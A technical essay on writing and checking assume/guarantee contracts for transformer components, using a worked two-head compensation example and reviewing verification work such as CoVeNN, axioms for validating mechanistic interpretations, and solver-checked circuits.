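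It is hard to tell where each case ends. In the examples that Luger and colleagues examined, the line-width head appeared to connect the two parts of every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried the years one after another in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. A contract based on the examples would have been wrong for 13 of the 1,000 years, and there had been no sign of this in the attention patterns or the features.

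A list of cases also has to specify what the head should do when an input matches none of them or more than one. More than a quarter of the benefit from Pythia's successor head came in situations outside all four behaviours. A contract covering only those four would allow the head to write anything in the remaining situations, and any later component that reads the same stream would have to work regardless. For "the First Limited Corporation", which matches two cases, the contract would need to specify how the head divides its output between "Second" and "FLC". A longer list can fill some of these gaps, but it adds more cases to check.

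If the head follows one general rule, its contract can be shorter and can cover untested contexts. But a verifier must be able to decide whether the contract's assumption holds, and "some earlier content is relevant to what comes next" is too vague for that.

Another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 shows how a rule about words can fail. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of these, the head's attention from the country's name was stronger to the foreign city than to any other city. "The head attends to the place that doesn't belong" seems a reasonable summary of these results, but it doesn't fit one ordinary text in which the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a".

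The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written features related to Zambia at the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head was still comparing places, but the place was in the residual stream rather than in the word itself. An assumption about the stream could cover both situations, but not every case, since some texts that activate the head have nothing to do with places.

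A specification can also be too general. Wang and colleagues described a signal in the indirect object circuit that gives the position of the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues found that the signal depends on whether that name first appeared before or after the word "and". They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. Prompts with other names and extra text preserved 93% of the outputs' contribution to the logit difference, as long as the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. A specification that the signal gives the name's position in any sentence would therefore have failed when "and" was replaced.

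Even the label "induction head" is too broad to serve as a specification. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 of GPT-2 Small are both induction heads, but head 5.1 responds mostly when at least two tokens match, while head 5.5 responds to one. When Kissane and colleagues reduced the longer matches to a single token, head 5.1's attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's remained at 0.43.

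Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, try to avoid choosing between lists and rules. They object that researchers keep naming more heads without explaining how the heads are related. They describe a head by its singular vectors, which are directions calculated from its weight matrices. The head passes information from one token to another only if the two tokens match a pair of these directions and the source token also matches a direction in the matrices that determine what the head writes. These conditions form a finite list that can be derived from the weights without first naming a task.

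Cho and colleagues also report that words that carry little information by themselves, such as "he", generally absorb more from their context than specific words such as "Newton". They acknowledge that individual pairs of words depart from this average. For example, a male name affects "he" more than "she". The general tendency may help researchers understand attention, but a contract would have to account for the exceptions.

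A single head may also be the wrong unit. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) points out that several heads can share one computation, so that the regularity appears only when their outputs are added together in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens, though they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. An engineer could write one contract for a group of heads that follows a simple rule none of its members follows alone, provided that somebody can identify which heads belong to the group.

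## Contracts for a component that compensates: a worked example

An invented network with two heads is small enough to write out in full, so it is easy to compare different contracts for a component that compensates. The early head writes an amount e towards the answer, normally 2. The later head reads e and writes

b = 0.7(2 − e)

in the same direction, and the answer's score is e + b. In the intact network the later head writes nothing, so the score is 2. Ablating the early head sets e to 0, the later head writes 1.4, and the score falls to 1.4. The later head has made up 70% of the loss, about the share that McGrath and colleagues measured at the middle layers of Chinchilla 7B. Its role changed, but neither head's function did. The straight line is a simplification, though a fair one, since Ahmad and colleagues found that most of the downstream units they tested respond to an upstream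 signal roughly in this way.

### Three contracts for the later head

Suppose an engineer has to prove that the score stays above 1 whether or not the early head works. All three of these contracts are true of the later head:

| Contract | Assumption | Guarantee | Score it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | e is between 1.8 and 2 | b is between 0 and 0.14 | 1.8 to 2.14, but only while the early head works |
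| Wide | e is between 0 and 2 | b is between 0 and 1.4 | 0 to 3.4 |
| Relational | e is between 0 and 2 | b = 0.7(2 − e) | 1.4 to 2 |

The narrow contract describes normal operation well but doesn't constrain the head's behavior under ablation. When e = 0, the contract's assumption fails, so a head that wrote −5 would still satisfy the contract.

The wide contract covers the ablation, but its guarantee is too weak. It permits b = 0 when e = 0 and b = 1.4 when e = 2, although the later head never produces either combination. Adding the two ranges treats e and b as independent, but b is high exactly when e is low.

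Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, encountered the same problem in real, though tiny, transformers. They trained 151 models with a single attention head to output the largest of four numbers, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Some of the proofs needed the minimum of a sum f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimising the two terms separately takes little computation, but it lets y take one value in f and another in g. To remedy this, they averaged g over z, which leaves a quantity that depends only on y, and moved that average into the first term. In one type of proof, this raised the average guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

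In the two-head network, e is the shared variable. The relational contract keeps it, so the engineer can substitute the formula for b and get

score = e + 0.7(2 − e) = 1.4 + 0.3e

which runs from 1.4 to 2 and proves the requirement. There is nothing irregular about a guarantee that mentions the input. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, describe a tool for combining contracts in which assumptions may mention only inputs, while guarantees may mention both inputs and outputs.

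But the order of combination matters. When one component feeds another, Pacti's composition removes the variable that passes between them. If the engineer combined the two heads first, e would disappear, and the result would only bound b between 0 and 1.4. Combining the later head with the final addition first gives 1.4 + 0.3e, and the engineer can put in the early head's range afterwards. Incer and colleagues acknowledge that the order can matter and plan to let users choose which outputs to keep. Anyone analyzing a transformer would need that option constantly, because whatever one head writes stays in the residual stream for every later component to read.

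Contract theory also ranks the three contracts by refinement. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (2020) informally says that one contract refines another if it assumes less but guarantees more. The relational contract refines both the narrow and the wide contracts. Neither of those refines the other, since the wide one covers more inputs and the narrow one gives a tighter guarantee on the inputs it covers.

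An engineer who didn't have the formula could approximate it with a list of narrow contracts, dividing the range of e into n equal slices and giving b its own range in each. The contracts would then prove that the score is between 1.4 − 1.4/n and 2 + 1.4/n. One slice is the same as the wide contract, and two prove only a range of 0.7 to 2.7. Four are enough to prove a score above 1, and ten prove a range of 1.26 to 2.14. But if the head responded to six separate signals instead of one, ten slices of each would make a million cases.

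### A second context

Now suppose that the later head follows the old rule in prose, but in numbered lists it reinforces the early head by writing b = 0.5e. On lists, the intact score is 3, and ablating the early head reduces it to 0. The contract therefore needs two modes, each with its own requirement and result.

In Champion and Tinelli's treatment, such a contract assumes that at least one mode's requirement holds and guarantees the result of every mode whose requirement holds. A tool can therefore check, without examining the component, whether the modes cover every permitted situation. Modes that overlap can conflict. If a list written in full sentences counted as both prose and a list, b would have to equal both 0.7(2 − e) and 0.5e, which is possible only when e is about 1.17. For any other value of e, no head could satisfy the contract.

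Establishing which mode applies is harder. The later head reads a vector, not a label such as "prose", and some signal c in that vector determines which rule it follows. Its contract therefore has to be about c, and some earlier component has to guarantee that c is on for lists and off for prose. Without that guarantee, the engineer must allow for both rules. The score could then be 1.4 + 0.3e or 1.5e, anywhere from 0 to 3, and the proof fails even for prose.

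*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that contracts are not enough if the interface between two components doesn't preserve the meaning they depend on. Ablation can also break the interface. If the early head also writes the context signal c, removing that head removes both c and e. The later head might then apply the list rule to prose and write 0.5 × 0 = 0, providing no compensation.

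### Errors that add up

A real head would follow the formula only approximately. Suppose the contract guarantees that b is within 0.2 of 0.7(2 − e). The score then lies between 1.2 and 2.2, which is still good enough. Allowing an error of 0.2 is not especially pessimistic, because a contract has to cover the largest error. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to the responses of downstream units. When they tested these lines on intermediate settings of the upstream signal, the median error was 9% of a unit's response range, which would be about 0.13 here.

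With 20 such components writing to the score, the errors can add up to 4, twice the normal score. The total would probably be smaller: if each error were +0.2 or −0.2 at random, independently of the others, it would typically be about 0.9. But the proof can use this estimate only if the errors are shown to be independent, and components that read the same stream could easily err in the same direction.

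When components form a chain, errors can also grow along the way. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the rule for a simplified network, where K is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs:

error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

With a new error of 0.2 at each of 20 layers, the limit depends almost entirely on K:

| K | Largest error after 20 layers |
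|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 1.7 | about 11,600 |

For a layer built like the two-head example, K can be 0.3 or 1.7, depending on the contract. The layer passes e along and adds b, which changes by 0.7 for each unit of e. If the contract gives only the size of that response, the proof must allow for the worse direction, so K is 1 + 0.7 = 1.7. If it also gives the sign, K is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Compensation therefore helps a verifier who has a relational contract, because it shrinks upstream errors by 70% at every step.

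Gross and colleagues met the unfavourable case in practice when they replaced several weight matrices with simple approximations, each with a small error. Assuming the worst about how these errors combined gave an upper bound orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't compound, and suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports informative bounds for single MLP layers of a small story-writing model, but none for the model as a whole.

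### Many writers to one stream

So far the later head has read only e. In a transformer it would read s = e + r, where r is what all the other components have written along the same direction. Its rule would be b = 0.7(2 − s), so the contract b = 0.7(2 − e) is false whenever r is not zero.

Replacing e with s makes the contract true again, but the engineer now has to bound r. If ten other components can each write between −0.1 and 0.1, then r is between −1 and 1. If their output also counts directly towards the answer, the score is 1.4 + 0.3s. This ranges only from 1.1 to 2.3 because the later head compensates for those components too. If the later head reads their output but that output doesn't directly affect the answer, the score is 1.4 + 0.3e − 0.7r. This ranges from 0.7 to 2.7, so the proof fails.

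Ten is also small compared with the number of components that can affect a head in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. The head's input includes the outputs of 132 earlier heads and 11 MLP layers, and the bound on r needs a guarantee from each of these 143 components. A sum may also be the wrong form. Ahmad and colleagues found that in models where two upstream neurons carried the signal, slightly disturbing both at once moved downstream units by more than the sum of the responses to disturbing each alone. A contract for such a unit needs an extra term for the pair, and 143 components form 10,153 pairs.

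### What the weights already specify

Despite these difficulties, every component has a fixed specification, because its weights specify it completely. That specification is as complicated as the component itself, and even a component with random weights has one, so its existence proves very little. A head in GPT-2 Small has nearly 200,000 weights, while the relational contract in the example uses only the numbers 0.7 and 2 and the range of e.

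The useful questions are how short a contract can be, whether the upstream components can establish its assumption, and how tight its guarantee is. These requirements pull against one another, and Gross and colleagues measured the tension between length and tightness for whole models:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Analyse its three main paths separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
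| Also simplify within the paths | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Running the model on every input corresponds to using the weights as the specification. Separating the paths cut the computation by a factor of about four million, with a loss of less than five percentage points. The further simplifications cut it by only another factor of 16, with a loss of 25 points. So a specification can be much shorter than the weights and still be informative, at least for a model with one head and no MLP layers.

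### Lamport's objection

The best argument against contracts is that, even if all this is true, the short, tight contracts an engineer needs will usually be unavailable or take more work than they save. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport made this argument about ordinary concurrent systems in *Composition* (1998). No real process works in a completely arbitrary environment, so someone has to invent an assumption about each process's environment and then prove it. Lamport argues that, in the best case, the engineer goes through the same steps as in a direct proof. His example in a summary of *Composition* is mutual exclusion, the requirement that two processes never use a resource at the same time. The natural way to prove it is to find a property of the whole system and show that every process preserves it, so studying the processes in isolation is the wrong place to start.

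The two-head network illustrates his point well. The 2 in the later head's contract is the early head's normal output, so writing that contract required looking at both heads. The direct proof is one line, 1.4 + 0.3e, and the contract only added an assumption to check.

Experience with engineered systems is not very encouraging either. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, found that success depended critically on building suitable simplified models of the components. Cobleigh and Avrunin tried every way of dividing a set of systems in two. Contracts let them verify larger systems than whole-system checking could in only a few cases, and those systems were only slightly larger, though they call the result preliminary. Engineers at least design their systems with interfaces in mind, whereas nothing in a language model's training rewards a head for having a simple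 contract.

Lamport allows two exceptions. Decomposition is worth the extra work when the pieces are small enough for a computer to check automatically, and it is unavoidable when a component may be used in several different systems. The second exception closely fits ablation, because each ablation puts the surviving components into a different network. Removing different subsets of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads gives 2¹⁴⁴ networks, too many to analyse one by one. Once a relational contract for a later head is proved, it holds in every one of these networks that satisfies its assumption. If an engineer edits or compresses an earlier head, only the assumption needs checking again.

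A contract can also cover more than one head. In his summary, Lamport recommends flexibility about what counts as a process, and an engineer could put both heads of the example under one contract: as long as e is between 0 and 2, the pair writes between 1.4 and 2. The compensation is then internal to the pair, and no other component's contract has to mention it. This works well for two heads, but in the models that Gupta and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda studied, compensation could involve dozens of heads, or different neurons from one token to the next. A group containing every component that can compensate could include most of the later layers, and its contract might be no easier to write than one for the whole model.

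## Attempts to check parts of networks against written specifications

A group of components that compensate for one another can have a simple contract if it is large enough to contain all the compensation. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) splits a 110-layer network into three parts and uses a program, CoVeNN, to work out the contracts between them. The paper is not about compensation, but its parts are large enough to contain it. The contracts are purely numerical. Other researchers have tried to check explanations, such as "this layer turns the text into a list of clauses", which is harder because somebody has to define what it means for an explanation to be true of a set of weights.

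### Computing the bounds between parts

CoVeNN relies on an existing verifier, a program that proves statements of the form "if the input lies within these ranges, the output meets this condition". Two leading verifiers, NeuralSAT and αβ-CROWN, need more memory as a network gets deeper. On a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, both handled image classifiers of nine residual blocks (groups of layers that add their output to a running sum) and ran out of memory at twelve. CoVeNN avoids this by giving the verifier one part at a time:

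1. **Cut the network.** CoVeNN cuts between layers. It prefers late cuts and cuts that few values cross, and it makes each part as large as the verifier can handle.
2. **Compute safe ranges.** For every neuron at a cut, the verifier computes a range that certainly contains all the values the neuron can take. If the last part meets the output condition for everything in its input ranges, the proof is finished.
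3. **Sample.** Usually the safe ranges are too wide for that. CoVeNN then searches for inputs that push each neuron as low and as high as possible. The resulting range is narrower, but the search may have missed the true extremes.
4. **Guess.** CoVeNN picks the neurons with the widest ranges, between 64 and 256 of them depending on the setting, and guesses a range for each that lies between the sampled one and the safe one.
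5. **Check and loosen.** The verifier tries to prove each guess. If it falls short by some amount, CoVeNN loosens the guess by exactly that amount, so the final range is always a proved one.
6. **Try again.** The verifier checks the last part with the tightened ranges. CoVeNN repeats the process for up to four rounds or one hour.

The lower end of a guess is

L(guess) = L(sampled) − F × (L(sampled) − L(safe))

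where F is a third or a half, and the upper end mirrors it. Each part's proved ranges are the next part's assumption, so the composition rule for contracts extends the result to the whole network.

Duong and colleagues illustrate the loop with a small network that has two inputs, one between −2 and 2 and the other between −1 and 1. They want to prove that the first output always exceeds the second. Two neurons sit at the cut:

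| Ranges at the cut | First part stays inside them | Second part meets the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Safe: ±5 and ±10 | proved | not proved |
| Sampled: ±2 and ±4 | false | not proved |
| Guessed: ±3 and ±5 | not proved | not proved |
| Loosened: ±4 and ±7 | proved | proved |

(The guess is only illustrative. With F at a third, the formula would give ±3 and ±6.)

### Seven networks and 140 properties

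The tests used four image classifiers and three variational autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it. Duong and colleagues trained the networks on small colour photographs and wrote 20 properties for each network. The classifier properties required the predicted label to stay the same when no pixel changed by more than a set amount. The autoencoder properties required the rebuilt image to stay close to the original under such changes.

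| Network | Layers | Neurons | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN, steps 1–2 only | CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 43,000 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Classifier, 6 blocks | 20 | 283,000 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Classifier, 12 blocks | 38 | 627,000 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Classifier, 18 blocks | 56 | 700,000 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
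| Classifier, 36 blocks | 110 | 1,032,000 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

*Properties proved, out of 20 for each network, with NeuralSAT as the underlying verifier.*

CoVeNN proved 59 properties with αβ-CROWN as its underlying verifier, compared with 11 for αβ-CROWN alone. Duong and colleagues attribute much of the gap between 59 and 95 to a layer type in the autoencoders that αβ-CROWN supports poorly.

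For the largest classifier, cutting the network was enough, and tightening the ranges added nothing. For the classifier with 18 blocks, tightening the ranges of about 6% of the neurons by about 5% each doubled the number of proofs. Small differences in a contract can therefore determine whether a proof succeeds. CoVeNN never shows that a property is false, and returns "unknown" when it fails to find a proof. For 42 of the 140 properties, no tool in the comparison found a proof or a counterexample.

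### Compensation inside a numerical contract

Compensation is not a problem for these proofs, because a range at a cut covers every value inside it, whatever produced the value. In the small example, the second part meets its condition for any pair of values within ±4 and ±7. Zero lies inside both ranges, so the guarantee still holds if either neuron at the cut is zero-ablated. After an ablation inside the first part, the verifier would have to check the ranges at the cut again, because it proved that part's guarantee for the original weights. If the values still fell inside the ranges, the rest of the proof would stand.

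The position of the cut also affects what CoVeNN can prove. Suppose it cut the two-head network between the heads, so that only the early head's output e crosses the cut, with a range of 0 to 2. The later head and the final addition would then be in the same part, and a verifier that tracks linear relations could prove that the score is between 1.4 and 2, as the relational contract did. If the cut came after both heads, and their outputs crossed it as separate numbers, CoVeNN would record one range for each and prove no more than the wide contract did.

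The ranges also don't describe what a part is for. A first part that always output zeros would satisfy the contract of ±4 and ±7, and so would one that computed something unrelated within those limits. The ranges apply only to one image and one size of disturbance, and CoVeNN computes new ones for the next property, so the contract is correct but is not a lasting specification of the part.

Extending the method to language models would probably be hard for the same reason. The ranges in these tests are fairly narrow because every input is a slight variation on one photograph. But a contract for an attention head has to cover all the text that satisfies its assumption, and a range wide enough for ordinary text might allow almost anything.

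Before CoVeNN, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) applied contracts to neural networks at a coarser scale. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* treated a whole network as one component of a larger system, such as a self-driving vehicle. The approach doesn't require looking inside the network, so it doesn't address compensation between the network's parts.

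### Axioms for explanations

Corina Păsăreanu later co-wrote a paper on the other kind of check, *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025), which sets out conditions that an explanation of a network should meet. The explanation must be a program with as many steps as the network has parts. The network works with vectors and the program with symbols, so the researcher must also supply two translations for each step. An *abstraction* α turns vectors into symbols, and a *concretisation* γ turns symbols back into vectors.

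Palumbo and colleagues then state four axioms, each of which has to hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a chosen distribution:

| Axiom | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | the network's translated state after the first i parts, and the program's state after its first i steps |
| Component equivalence | the network's translated state after part i, and the result of running step i of the program on the translated state before it |
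| Prefix replaceability | the network's answer before and after the program replaces the first i parts |
| Component replaceability | the network's answer before and after the program replaces part i alone |

Two further axioms require a way to compile the program back into a network with either the same weights or the same architecture. Palumbo and colleagues leave these for future work.

Component equivalence is close to a contract for a single part. Written out, it is

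α(state after part i) = step i (α(state before part i))

which, like the relational contract for the later head, ties the output to the input. But it only has to hold on most inputs, and only on states that the intact network produces from the chosen distribution. A later head that had been tested in this way might do something quite different after an ablation.

The exceptions can also add up across the parts until no guarantee remains, as with contracts that each hold on only 95% of tokens. Palumbo and colleagues therefore test the prefixes directly instead of deriving guarantees about them from the parts. This is sensible for checking an explanation, but it gives up local reasoning, because testing a prefix involves everything up to that point.

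### A transformer that solves logic puzzles

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer they had trained on the 2-SAT problem. Each input is a formula made of ten clauses, with up to five variables. A clause such as "x₀ is true or x₂ is false" requires at least one of its two conditions to hold, and the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all ten clauses. The model has two layers, with one attention head in the first and four in the second, and was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

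In their explanation, the first layer groups the text into clauses. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 MLP neurons each test the formula against some of the 32 possible assignments and become active if the tests succeed. If any of the 34 is active, the model answers that the formula can be satisfied.

For the first step, the clauses that α read from the network's vectors matched those in the text on every test formula, ignoring order within a clause. Yet replacing the first layer with this step changed up to 4.2% of the model's answers. (All the error rates here are upper ends of 95% confidence bounds.) The vectors contain more than the list of clauses, and the second layer evidently uses some of the extra information. A contract's guarantee can therefore be true of one component and still omit something the next one needs.

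Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simpler one, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which also allow for assignments that make a neuron less active.

| | Lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about at least one of the 34 neurons | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Model's answer changes after replacement | 0.29% | 1.28% |
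| The same, without amplification | 13.5% | 24.9% |

The lists describe the neurons less accurately but do better on the replacement test. A likely reason is the "or" at the end. A satisfiable formula needs only one active neuron, so an incorrect description of another neuron usually does no harm. The lists probably also make neurons active more readily, because no assignment on them can inhibit a neuron.

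The last row shows how much the result depends on the translation back into vectors. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when they replaced the neurons with the program. Without this amplification, replacement changed the answer far more often. The replacement test therefore evaluates the description and the chosen γ together.

The choice of α can be just as important. Palumbo and colleagues also tested an existing explanation of a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. When they treated two internal states as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream, the explanation matched perfectly on the test inputs. When they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place, ε was 1, so the axioms gave no assurance. They acknowledge the trade-off. If states count as equal whenever they have the same effect,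 a test of the internal state misses the same errors as a test of the answer.

### How compensation hides a wrong specification

In the 2-SAT model, redundancy among neurons hides the errors. Self-repair can also hide errors in a replacement test. In the two-head network, the early head writes 2. Suppose a specification wrongly claims that it writes 1, and a researcher tests this by replacing the head's output with 1. The later head reads 1 and writes 0.7, so the score is 1.7 instead of 2. The test shows an error of only 0.3, although the specification is off by 1.

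| Value inserted for the early head | Score if the later head responds | Score if the later head is held at its usual output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 2 | 2 |
| 1 (wrong specification) | 1.7 | 1 |
| 0 (head removed) | 1.4 | 0 |

If later components compensate for a fraction c of any change, the error the test measures for a specification is 1 − c times the true error, so every specification would pass if compensation were complete.

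The test is even more lenient if it checks only the top-ranked answer. If a rival answer scores 1.5, the right answer still wins with 1.7, and the specification passes with no error. If the later head were held at its usual output, the right answer would score 1 and the rival would win.

Replacement tests can also overstate a specification's error. In numbered lists, the later head in the example reinforces the early one, so inserting 1 lowers the score from 3 to 1.5, and the measured error is 1.5. A researcher who knew only the replacement test results would conclude that the specification was much worse for lists than for prose, although it is equally wrong in both.

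One fairly simple remedy is to hold later components at their usual outputs, which measures the direct effect of the error. The other is to compare the specification with what the head writes, as component equivalence does. The comparison works only if α distinguishes the values. If α recorded only "pushes towards the answer", it would treat 1 and 2 as the same.

### Circuits checked by a solver

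In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) encountered this kind of masking in a model the size of GPT-2 Small. Somani aimed to prove claims about circuits with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver receives the circuit and the negation of the claim. If no input satisfies both, the claim is proved for all the inputs in question. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample.

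Somani defines four claims about a circuit, each for a fixed list of prompts and a few candidate answers:

- It gives the same answer as a short reference program on every prompt.
- Its answer stays the same when irrelevant parts of the prompt change.
- Each of its connections is necessary, in the sense that deleting it changes the answer on at least one prompt.
- Its answer survives any change of up to ε in every entry of the final residual stream.

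The last claim goes beyond anything that running the model on a list of prompts could establish, since it covers infinitely many states. If the final step has no normalisation, the largest safe change has an exact formula. For the answer y and a rival t,

largest safe change = (logit of y − logit of t) / Σ|w_y − w_t|

where w_y and w_t are the unembedding directions of the two answers and the sum runs over the entries of the stream.

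Somani first proved all four claims on 128 prompts per task for two circuits in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters. One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation, and the other selects a square or curly bracket.

The direct approach failed at the size of GPT-2 Small. Somani had already trained a variant with simpler attention and activation functions and removed its normalisation, with little loss of accuracy. But circuits he extracted from it kept failing on a few new prompts, which had not been used to select them. One circuit for brackets was right on 247 of 256 new prompts, and a later one on 255 of 256. A third was right on all 512, but it contained all 144 attention heads. For quotation marks, a circuit with 17 connections failed on one of 512 prompts.

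He therefore changed the model to fit the proof. For quotation marks, he replaced the attention patterns of heads 7.11 and 9.0 with short programs that choose tokens by identity and position, and kept the matrices that determine what the heads write. After some retraining, he selected the circuit again. It now had three connections, running from the token encoding through the first MLP layer and head 7.11 to the answer. All four claims held for 1,280 listed prompts with ε at 0.01, and the whole check took 67 seconds.

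The proof concerns the altered model, and Somani makes no claims about the original model or other prompts. He found a counterexample outside the list.

### Programs that made no difference

Somani found the masking when he checked whether the programs contributed to the model's performance. He removed heads 7.11 and 9.0 from the original model, and it still chose the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so other components could evidently do the same job. When he installed the two programs without retraining, the model was right on 1,257.

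A replacement test that measured only the model's answers would have given these programs a score of 98.2%. Removing the two heads would have scored 98.1%, so the test could hardly distinguish replacing the heads with a specification from removing them.

Retraining the whole model did not solve this. The model then answered all 1,280 prompts correctly, but Somani could delete both programs without changing any answers, because the rest of the network had learned to handle the remaining prompts. He eventually froze every other parameter and trained only the two heads' matrices. Removing the heads also removes whatever these matrices learn, so this training cannot create a new way for the network to answer without them. The network still had its existing way, and it answered 1,256 prompts correctly with both heads removed.

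The final proof covers only the three-connection circuit, with everything else deleted, including the backup route. Removing head 7.11 from this circuit leaves it right on exactly half the prompts, no better than guessing. In the full model, 143 other heads and 11 other MLP layers write to the same residual stream. The fourth claim would cover their influence if they changed no entry of the final stream by more than about 0.015, the smallest safe change on any of the prompts, but they very probably write far more than that. Somani ran the full model and found that it also answers all 1,280 prompts correctly, but he did not derive this result from the circuit's specification.

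He also had a specification, a small program for tracking quotation marks, that matched every example used to fit it. The solver still found a three-symbol input on which the program gave the wrong mark. Such counterexamples are useful for writing contracts because they indicate which condition the program lacks.

### Proofs that assume the worst

Replacement tests fill the gaps in an explanation with whatever the network does. In their compact proofs, Gross and colleagues instead set everything the explanation leaves out to the values that would reduce the model's performance most, which they call a *pessimal* ablation. If the model still gets an input right, the proof counts that input as correct.

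A wrong explanation therefore can't produce a false guarantee, only a less precise one. If someone claims that the early head in the example writes 1, the proof has to include a limit on how far that claim is from what the weights compute, which here is 1. The proof can then use only the fact that e is between 0 and 2, and without the later head's formula, this proves no more than the wide contract. Compensation improves the guarantee only if the proof accounts for it.

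Gross and colleagues explain in two parts how the models pick the largest of four numbers. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, with attention growing about 3.4 times for each step up, and it copies what it attends to. To use the first part in a proof, they replaced the matrix that determines attention with a much simpler one that depends only on the size of the number attended to. Across the 151 models, the closer the real matrix was to this simple form, the higher the accuracy they could prove with a proof of the same length.

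*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade mechanistic explanations, because accurate explanations allow tighter bounds and simple ones allow shorter proofs. But the grade also depends on the proof writer's skill. With the same simplification of the path that bypasses the attention head, one method of bounding the leftover error guaranteed an accuracy of 63%, while a cruder method guaranteed only about 0.0003%.

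The method has also not yet been tested on models with self-repair, because these models have no component after the attention head that could respond to changes in the head's output.

### Splitting a classifier by class

CoVeNN and the axioms take a division into parts as given or choose one for convenience. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, ask whether a trained network can be divided meaningfully at all. They consider networks that sort inputs into classes, and look for one smaller network per class whose scores together give the original prediction. A network counts as *decompositional* if such a division meets two conditions:

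- Near the decision boundary, where a small change to the input can change the predicted class, the divided network disagrees with the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
- The parts are really distinct. Any two of them share at most a fraction γ of the units they use between them, and each part is smaller than the original by at least a fraction η.

The second condition rules out trivial solutions, such as using a full copy of the network for every class. Lee and colleagues focus on the decision boundary because a divided network can keep its average accuracy while classifying many inputs near the boundary differently.

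The test, called SAVED, starts with one copy of the network for each class. To find inputs near the boundary, it changes an input until the prediction flips, then repeatedly halves the distance between the two versions. Next, it learns which neurons or channels to delete from each copy while keeping the remaining weights frozen. Finally, it measures disagreement on inputs where the top two classes have similar scores, and checks the size and overlap of the resulting parts.

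Lee and colleagues tested convolutional networks, language transformers and vision transformers. The language transformers largely passed, while the vision models often failed near the boundary. Since vision transformers have much the same architecture as language transformers, the task seems to matter more than the architecture. The comparison may not be quite fair, though, because the halfway point between two images is still roughly an image, while sentences have no such midpoint.

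The paper's generalization from a sample to all inputs is also weaker than it appears. With n sampled inputs, a theorem bounds the error of the measured disagreement by √(ln(2/δ)/2n) with probability at least 1 − δ. But the measurement averages only over inputs near the boundary, so n should be the number of those inputs. If 500 of 10,000 inputs are near the boundary and δ is 5%, the bound is about 6 percentage points, not 1.4. The theorem also assumes that a small difference between scores means a short distance to the boundary, which may not hold.

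The definition that Lee and colleagues call a contract is between the original network and the divided one. None of the parts relies on another's output, so the definition doesn't address how one attention head's guarantee could support a later head's assumption. Compensation may also make the test easier to pass. If the remaining neurons make up for those that SAVED deletes, a small part can reproduce the original network's decisions without its neurons doing what they did in the full network.
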